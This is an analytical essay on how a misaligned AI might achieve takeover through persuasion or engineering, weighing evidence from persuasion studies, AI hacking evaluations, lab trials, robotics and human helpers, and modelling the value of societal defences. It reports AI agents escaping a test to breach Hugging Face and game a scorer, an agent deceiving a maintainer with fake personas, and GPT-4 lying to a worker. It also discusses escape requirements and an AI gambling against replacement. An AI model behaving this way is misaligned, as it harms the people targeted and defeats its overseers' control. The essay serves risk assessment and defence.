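The best AI systems now outperform every kind of expert tested so far at changing a stranger's stated opinion in a short text conversation. They are also better than professional fundraisers at raising very small donations by text. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will hardly outperform trained people now looks doubtful for persuasion in general, although neither task required people to act against their interests in any serious way.

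The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI can talk anyone into anything. Slightly more than half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI, even though agreeing required no sacrifice. But the evidence doesn't rule out such a skill, because no published experiment has combined high stakes, long contact and a need for secrecy.

Companies already hire testers to trick their employees into revealing passwords, and a better experiment could build on that practice. Several large firms would get their staff to agree, months in advance, to unannounced security tests. Researchers would randomly assign employees to an AI, a professional human tester or a plain written request. The aim, over three months, would be to get each employee to break a real rule, for example by connecting a harmless dummy server, and to keep quiet about it. Some employees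 would also have an independent AI adviser to consult. If human testers succeeded with 10% of employees and the AI with 20%, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The researchers would have to count how many employees reported the approach as well as how many complied. Suppose that 20% complied and 30% reported it, each independently of the others. An AI that approached ten people would have an 89% chance of finding at least one helper, but a 97% chance of being reported. If only 1% of employees reported it, the chance of a report would fall below 10%. If an AI could keep reporting that low among experienced staff when human testers couldn't, that would be much stronger evidence for a social route to takeover than a further gain of a few points on an opinion scale.

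## What engineering have AI systems done so far?

Engineering is easier to test than persuasion, because a program works or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it. AI systems have become very good at working out how to make things, at least where the result is text or code, but they are much worse at actually making them, which engineering also requires.

### Mathematics and software

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. They kept to the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four problems, but people had to translate the questions into a formal computer language first, and some of the answers took days.

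Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, worked on open problems, unlike contest problems, which have known solutions. A language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model then tries to improve the best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the usual method, from 1969. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which Google says frees up about 0.7% of its computing power. AlphaEvolve improved a huge physical system just by writing code, but only because Google had already built the system and was willing to run the code.

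A takeover would need much longer projects than these. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and giving the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best models of the day at around 110 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR re-estimated 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the update, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

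These horizons don't measure ability at physical work, since the tasks involve only software. METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had already reached that limit.

If an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, a plan that needs ten tasks in a row to succeed, with no retries, would work about once in a thousand tries. But if the AI can tell that it has failed and start again, five independent attempts at one task give it a 97% chance of at least one success. Programmers can usually retry, burglars often can't, and people attacking a guarded computer network are somewhere in between.

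### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes the computers controlling industrial equipment.

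| Simulated network | Model | Reported (2026) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | Every completed run |
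| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks were small and had nobody defending them. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that its builders did not plant a way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and a typical one took about 15 hours and $168.

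The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection but no security staff, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

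The network also had no real users, so the models could not trick anyone into revealing a password. They succeeded by technical means alone, which is the kind of success a takeover through engineering would require.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices instead of a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. It solved none of the hardest challenges and couldn't break into fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. An AI could therefore become much better at breaking in without becoming better at going unnoticed, which matters for any takeover plan that needs months of secrecy.

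### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability when the models, without being asked to, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two outside research groups. Around 1,200 agents were involved in the week from 7 to 13 July. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating.

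Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and access credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) says that this was apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

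The incident answers the objection that the simulated tests leave out real defenders. Hugging Face had people and monitoring software protecting it, but the agents still got in, by exploiting flaws in its software rather than winning over an employee. Many of the agents also coordinated, as Karnofsky assumed copies of an AI could, although OpenAI was running them in separate environments. But they shared the narrow aim of cheating on a test, which is quite different from sharing a wish to take power.

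The agents also failed to keep what they had gained. Hugging Face detected them, removed them and replaced the stolen credentials. It used AI to notice the attack and work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Barak and Edelman expect this kind of defence, but it nearly went wrong. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the log because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run. Throughout the attack, the agents were running on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

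### Biology in the laboratory

The clearest evidence on whether AI's intellectual help improves results in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

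Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did somewhat better at the easiest part, keeping cells alive (68.8% against 55.3%), and generally got further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

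Some failures were intellectual, as the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Others were probably failures of physical technique, since both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, and video shows technique better than text does.

The trial is weak evidence about later systems, because better models can correct errors of thought and the models in the trial are now well over a year old. It is even weaker evidence about an AI that directs experts, who can spot wrong answers and think of follow-up questions that novices might miss, and who already have the manual skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs both a correct plan and competent handling, and that AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80%. Novices with a 10% chance of handling it competently would go from 2% success to 8%, an increase that a trial of this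 size would probably not detect. Experts with a 90% chance would go from 18% to 72%.

Professionals already use AI to design molecules. In June 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies against 52 targets, and that for half of them, testing at most 20 designs was enough to find one that attached to the target. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. They started from one tiny, very well-studied virus, and people made and tested the designs. A success rate of about 5% is remarkable for a machine-written genome, but it is far below what Yudkowsky's AI would need, because its design has to work when a stranger mixes the vials.

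Automated laboratories can take over some of the testing. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. GPT-5 planned about 36,000 reactions over six rounds, each building on the results of the last, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

An earlier example shows that the physical work isn't always the weak point. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that it had made no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders competently enough, but the software had misidentified the products.

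### Robots at work

Factories have used robots for decades, and more than two million operate in China, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*. Most are mechanical arms that repeat one movement quickly and precisely in a place engineers have arranged around them. An engineering route to takeover without human labour would need machines that can also handle changing jobs and surroundings. Manufacturers hope humanoid robots will do this, because factories already suit the human body.

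Robot makers report high success rates on some factory tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) quotes a 97% success rate for Aitu's robots at separating pieces of fabric, and describes another company's robot that did 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Aitu's figure applies to one type of product and one type of cloth, and its general manager told Xinhua that humanoid robots still can't run a whole production flow without people. They are also slow. In June 2026, Aitu's chief executive put their efficiency at 20% to 30% of a human worker's, in an interview for 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

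City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that, after a year at a Chinese car-parts factory, about a dozen humanoid robots had run for roughly 1,000 hours and handled 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. If the figures cover the whole group, one worker could have handled all 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. At a 98% success rate, a robot working steadily would mishandle a part about every half hour, so someone has to be there to correct its mistakes.

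The industry has tended to advertise larger numbers. According to Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), BMW reported that a robot called Figure 02 helped build more than 30,000 cars over ten months in 2025. The robot placed pieces of metal ready for welding. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a more useful measure from the manufacturer AGIBOT, which multiplies the number of robots by the hours they work unaided and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task.

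Unfamiliar situations are harder for these machines than repetitive work. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) cites executives who say that humanoids still struggle when a task departs from their programmed routine. Driverless taxis are the best example of robots that have partly overcome this. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and by September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do.

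### Is engineering ability arriving first?

The way AI systems are trained is one reason to expect them to be good at engineering. A developer can give a model a million programming problems, run every answer through automatic tests, and reinforce whatever passes. The same method works in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof line by line. No person has to read the answers, and thousands of attempts can run at once. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the recent speed-up to the growth of this kind of training, and predicts that progress will slow again once such training takes up a large share of developers' computing power.

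People and physical objects give feedback much more slowly. The persuasion study of 707 political issues needed almost 77,000 volunteers. The robots in the car-parts factory needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. Developers can simulate both voters and car parts, but a model may then learn tricks that work only in the simulation.

The results mostly fit this explanation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other fields and found much slower progress in self-driving. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, training on harmless, checkable tasks also produces an ability that an AI could use in a takeover.

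Hacking also seems to have advanced faster than persuasion, though the comparison is rough because hacking tests and opinion scales have no common unit. In AISI's tests, AI systems went from succeeding in three of ten attempts on a weakly defended network to twelve of twelve on a hardened one within eight months. In the persuasion research, models trained with far more computing power were only slightly more persuasive. But AI may be closer to superhuman, in the ordinary sense of the word, at persuasion than at hacking. AI systems have beaten professional persuaders in short text conversations, whereas completing a hacking task that takes an expert 20 hours doesn't necessarily make a model better than that expert.

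What AI systems can do outside a short test matters more for a takeover. They have broken into a real company by technical means, while customers with no special talent have persuaded AI shopkeepers to hand over stock. So the evidence favours engineering skill arriving before social skill, as long as the engineering happens inside computers. For physical work, it favours social skill arriving first, since an AI fundraiser already outperforms human professionals by text, while a humanoid robot in a garment factory works at a quarter of a tailor's speed.

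Two things could upset this order. First, automatic tests may overstate how good AI systems are at engineering, because training rewards whatever passes the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put days of effort into fooling a scorer, which wouldn't be possible with a power station or a vaccine because neither has a scorer. Second, some kinds of persuasion are also easy to check. A company that uses AI to sell things can count sales as automatically as passed tests, and it has millions of customers to practise on.

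## Does an engineering route still need human help at the start?

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario requires a human for one task, mixing the proteins. In the version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI publishes, this person does not know they are working for an AI.

Yudkowsky seems to think an AI could hire this help without being unusually persuasive. His essay lists several kinds of AI that would be dangerous the first time anyone ran them. One can design a nanosystem, get onto the internet and pay a person to put the ingredients together. Another, which unlike the first needs extraordinary social skill, can treat people "as manipulable machinery".

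### Hiring someone

Paying for help takes money and a believable reason for the job, but little persuasion. Plenty of people without charm hire strangers online every day, and an AI can ask a hundred contractors when it needs only one to agree. Superhuman persuasion would mean getting people to do things they would normally refuse at any price.

Finding someone competent is harder. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, only about one novice in twenty completed the core tasks, even with AI advice. An AI could hire a professional, but a professional is more likely to wonder what the material is for. Better engineering would help, because a design that needs less careful handling can be left to someone who knows less and asks fewer questions.

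People have killed while following instructions they say they misunderstood. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The women said they thought they were filming a prank show and that the organisers had already paid them for similar pranks. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one woman, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. But the organisers had met the women in person and rehearsed with them, which an AI working through messages could not do.

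### When AI agents have asked people for help

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team that later became METR tested whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, a lie that an ordinary person could have thought of, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for GPT-4 and gave it some hints.

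AI agents can now use such services more directly through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets them book people for errands and other physical tasks. Early press reports described far more people offering to work than jobs for them to do, and some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. The site discloses that the client may be an AI, so an AI may not need to hide what it is when hiring people for harmless jobs.

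An incident in July 2026 involved persuasion instead of payment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

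In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly believed the project would help it break into its target. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had spotted the code and warned the maintainer. The agent argued with him from one account and defended itself from another. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion before a test of the code proved him right.

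The agent set out to get a code reviewer to approve bad code in a public discussion, for nothing in return. This was hard in ways that hiring a courier is not, yet AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The set-up also encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. AISI can't yet tell how much the agent understood that the people were real. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will try to recruit people than of how good they are at it.

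The agent had more success with other AI agents. It left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found the messages and used accounts it had left behind. An AI could get some of its early help this way, but other software agents can't do physical work such as carrying boxes either.

### What does an AI without a body need?

During the start-up phase, an AI depends on people for almost every physical task. The table gives a rough judgement of what the AI could buy, when it would have to deceive someone, and what could replace the people.

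| Need | Can an AI buy it openly? | When it needs deception | What would replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, usually as part of renting computers | When the supplier would cut off a known rogue AI | Robots that run power stations, or solar panels and batteries |
| Chips | Yes, by renting or buying them | When the seller checks who the user is | Automated mines and chip factories |
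| Repair | Yes, and the rent often includes it | When a technician might notice something wrong | Robots with good hands and spare parts |
| Transport | Yes, for ordinary goods | When the carrier would refuse the cargo | Driverless vehicles and loading robots |
| Laboratory work | Yes, for routine work | When the laboratory would refuse if it knew the purpose | Automated laboratories that also load and clean themselves |

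A misaligned AI that still works for its developer gets the first three at the developer's expense. An escaped AI would have to find money and a legal front, and its bills and deliveries would leave records. Nearly everything in the last column needs robots. The AI might not have to build them. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots in ordinary use might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But today's robots still need people to repair them and correct their mistakes.

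### RAND's four requirements

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also examines what an AI would need in order to kill everyone, whether through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists four requirements in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*: the AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on after humans were gone. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these.

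The amount of social skill needed to meet the third requirement depends on the plan. To make the whole planet too hot for people, the AI would need a few hundred million tonnes of unusually powerful greenhouse gases. Producing them would take a large chemical industry, so the AI would have to deceive inspectors and governments for a long time, though it could recruit workers by paying them. A plan that used one small laboratory would involve far fewer people, and most of the difficulty would not be social.

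The fourth requirement matters because, as Vermeer points out, even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would then have to reach the survivors with few people left to run its power supply.

RAND's list sets out the requirements for extinction, though, and a takeover requires less. An AI that wanted control could keep people alive and working, so it wouldn't need to manage without them. Vermeer's team also chose three threats that people already recognise and did not analyse nanotechnology, so we can't infer from its results whether Yudkowsky's AI would need more than one helper.

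### From human hands to robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three stages in which machines could gradually replace human labour.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated growth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | Output rises about tenfold within a few years | AI can do the thinking, and people accept its directions |
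| Robot factories | Robots that build more robots | Robots double about once a year | Robots use today's physical technology, and AI does all the thinking |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that copy themselves | Machines double in days or weeks | Engineers can approach the speed at which living things reproduce |

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same sequence under slightly different names. They also cover the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would set. The third stage depends on the technology that titotal and other sceptics doubt, so the first two matter more here.

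In the first stage, an AI could watch through a worker's head-mounted camera and give instructions through an earpiece. The worker would need ordinary manual ability but little training. Many delivery drivers and warehouse workers already follow instructions from software, so this would extend a kind of work people accept for pay.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of the second stage by another method, using official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. He estimates that if robots and chips replaced all the workers, and the industries put everything they made into expanding, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumers instead, it would double every 20 months.

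The first few years would be slower because there would be so few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He thinks robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years, whereas doubling annually from 10,000 a year would take ten years to reach ten million. His build-up is faster because investors would bid machinery and construction workers away from other uses. Factories might employ more people than before while the boom lasted.

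This calculation assumes that an AI able to do any office job could also operate a robot, and that governments would allow the expansion. If both are true, a misaligned AI would hardly have to persuade anyone to build robots, because it could wait for investors to build them for profit. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

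An AI would find it much harder to build its robots in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, suggests that the build-up might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It also argues that the AI would be most vulnerable during this period, and that the work could be hard to hide because it would have to grow to the size of the world economy. A year looks very optimistic for the AI, since Binder's much slower start already assumes open use of American industry.

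Robots also don't have to do every job for the economy to grow quickly. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But the economy would still depend on the people doing that remaining work, who could halt it by stopping.

### Could AI systems survive without people?

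In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, meaning AI systems that could maintain and expand their own hardware and energy supply without people. Her test is whether the systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power supplies and buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make chips and find substitutes for whatever ran out. An AI that can run a power station doesn't meet the standard while people still do all the physical work there.

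Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will do so within ten. Timothy Lee, the journalist who compared takeover to a chess game, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee trace much of this gap to robots. Cotra suspects that the main weakness of today's humanoid robots is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee is more worried about hands, batteries and repairs, since a robot isn't much use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. Six years before their debate, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

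Lee also argues that much industrial knowledge exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about the power grid and data centres, and adds that an AI would have to test that it could do these jobs before it killed the people who do them. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do the most valuable of these jobs because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the others by trial and error.

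Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI could survive with far less than a working economy. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI, as clever as von Neumann, remains on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It wouldn't need the power grid. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades, so the AI would have time to collect more of both from empty houses and data centres. Each extra chip could run another copy. Eventually it could make chips with equipment much slower but simpler than today's, because it wouldn't have to compete on price.

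The arithmetic supports Byrnes if the robots are good enough. If every robot could build one more each year, two robots would become about two million in 20 years, while the first solar panels still worked. But today's robots can't maintain and copy themselves without people, and the leading AI models run on many chips at once. His example also assumes there are no human survivors. People could easily smash two robots and a solar panel, so a disease that spared 800,000 people could leave the AI in serious trouble.

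Byrnes shows that an AI might survive the end of civilisation, while AI Impacts mainly argues that counting on this would be reckless. An AI whose position is secure has good reason to wait until robots have taken over the essential jobs, but, as Shulman's rule implies, one that expects its developers to replace it next month has less to lose by gambling.

### How many helpers, and what must they know?

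Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to keep the world's AI systems running. An AI couldn't recruit that many people in secret, but it wouldn't need to, because they already work for ordinary wages and would presumably keep doing so as long as nothing seemed wrong. An AI's dependence on them affects when it can attack openly much more than how persuasive it needs to be beforehand.

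The extra help a particular plan needs can be much smaller. If nanotechnology worked as Yudkowsky imagines, a few days or weeks of help from one competent person might be enough. Breaking into computers may require no extra help, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, though the intruders still ran on hardware that people maintained. But a plan that depends on an army of robots could need millions of workers for years, unless people had already built the robots for their own purposes.

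Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of people an AI population needs could fall. Cotra suggests that it might eventually need only thousands, to do the work robots can't. At that point, she warns, a small number of willing or coerced people could be enough to sustain a takeover. Lee expects the number to stay much higher because the jobs are scattered. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to fix whatever the robots can't.

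Most of the people who helped an AI at the start would not need to know they were working for it. During the Second World War, thousands of young women in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated the machines that separated uranium for the first atomic bomb. Their supervisors taught them to keep the dials in the right range, and most of them learned what the machines were for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. They did know they were working for their own government's war effort, whereas the employees of a company that an AI secretly controlled might not know whom they were working for.

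Other jobs are harder to disguise. Someone hired to sabotage a secure building knows it is a crime, though they may think the client is a business rival or a foreign state. After an open attack, an AI that still lacked robots would have to get power-station workers and chip engineers to keep working for a known enemy, probably by threatening them or their families. That takes much more power over people than finding someone to mix the contents of a few vials.

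## How does the route change the value of defending institutions?

If an AI needs people to help it build a weapon, a defence against bribery and deception might also stop the weapon from being built. This is a societal defence, a measure outside the AI system that makes society harder to harm or capture. Other examples are secure software and disease surveillance. The value of such a defence depends on what the AI can do instead.

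### Two routes and one attempt

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a misaligned AI gets one attempt at takeover, knows its chances and picks the better of two routes. The social route succeeds with probability 0.6. The engineering route requires human help, which the AI gets with probability 0.8, and then technology that works, which has probability 0.625, so the route succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Without any defences, the AI takes the social route, and the risk of takeover is 0.6.

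Suppose a government makes its officials much harder to deceive, bribe or blackmail, which cuts the social route's chance of success to 0.2. The risk falls by 0.4 if the AI has no other route, but by only 0.1 if it can switch to the engineering route.

Suppose the defence also reaches the couriers and laboratory technicians an engineering route would need, halving the AI's chance of getting help. The engineering route's chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. That route is now the AI's better option, so the total risk has fallen by 0.35.

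| Defence covers | Social route | Engineering route | Risk, one attempt | Risk, both routes tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Officials | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Helpers | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Officials and helpers | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the AI can try both routes, and their chances of success are independent. Switching then matters less, because blocking either route always removes some risk.

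If there is only one attempt, a government that judged each measure separately would value protecting officials at 0.1 and protecting helpers at 0. It might reject both, although together they are worth 0.35.

Defences are most valuable against steps that several takeover routes share. An AI trying to corrupt a minister and an AI trying to get a technician to mix chemicals both need money, computers to run on and people who won't report them. A habit of reporting strange requests would hinder both plans.

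It would do little about the handover route. If that route had a 0.3 chance of success in the example, an AI facing both defences would stay useful and wait, and the risk would be 0.3 instead of 0.25.

### Would an AI really switch?

MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's case, compares AI that is smarter than people to the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish always plays to win, but it changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it. MIRI expects such AI to respond to human defences in the same way.

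An AI attempting a takeover can't change plans as freely as a chess program, which can see every legal move. If it has spent a year winning a minister's trust, it can't use that trust to set up a laboratory overnight. It would need new contacts and equipment, and acquiring each of them would give people another chance to notice.

Human attackers sometimes switch methods when one is blocked. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Ordinary criminals seem less persistent. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting, and found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in only about a quarter of the comparisons. An AI set on taking over would probably be more like the hijackers, since it wants one particular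 result and has a reason to keep looking for a way to get it. The Mythos 5 agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code was using social means to reach a technical target.

An AI also has to know about the defence to switch routes. In the example, an AI that doesn't know takes the social route and succeeds with probability 0.2, so the defence is worth the full 0.4. But a secret defence can't deter attacks.

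### Making an attack not worth trying

Barak and Edelman distinguish three ways in which societies deal with bad actors. Prevention makes a harmful act harder, as a lock does. Deterrence threatens punishment, such as prison or nuclear retaliation. Alignment gives someone values that make them not want to do it, as parents try to do with children. They think research on AI takeover has concentrated on alignment because researchers assume a powerful AI would defeat prevention and deterrence. Barak and Edelman doubt that assumption. They also point out that work on prevention is useful against human criminals now, even if no AI ever attacks.

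Under Shulman's rule for when a rational AI turns hostile, prevention lowers the AI's chance of success, deterrence makes failure worse for it, and alignment changes which outcomes it values. The AI in the earlier illustration attacks only if its chance of success is above 40%. It would attack an undefended society, where its chance is 60%, or one that protected only its officials, where its chance is 50%. It would not attack a society that protected both officials and helpers, where its chance is 25%. Protecting both groups would therefore cut the risk from that AI from 60% to zero, as long as its chance of success did not rise above 40%.

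Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies on this kind of deterrence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts that a biological war against an advanced AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks a high probability of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking.

Making failure worse for the AI is harder. If people could lower the value of failure from 0 to −0.5, the AI in the illustration would need a 60% chance of success before it attacked. But failure already means that people shut the AI down, and it isn't clear what else they could threaten. They could do more by making cooperation better. For instance, they could promise to store old models instead of deleting them, which would help if the AI cared about that and believed them.

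An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon is hard to deter because it has little to gain from cooperating. If it values cooperation at only 0.05, it would attack even the best-defended society in the example.

### The case that no defence will hold

Yudkowsky and Soares think the probabilities in any such model would stay close to 1 against a superintelligence, whatever people did. The relevant chapter of their book is titled "We'd Lose", although its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, more mildly calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

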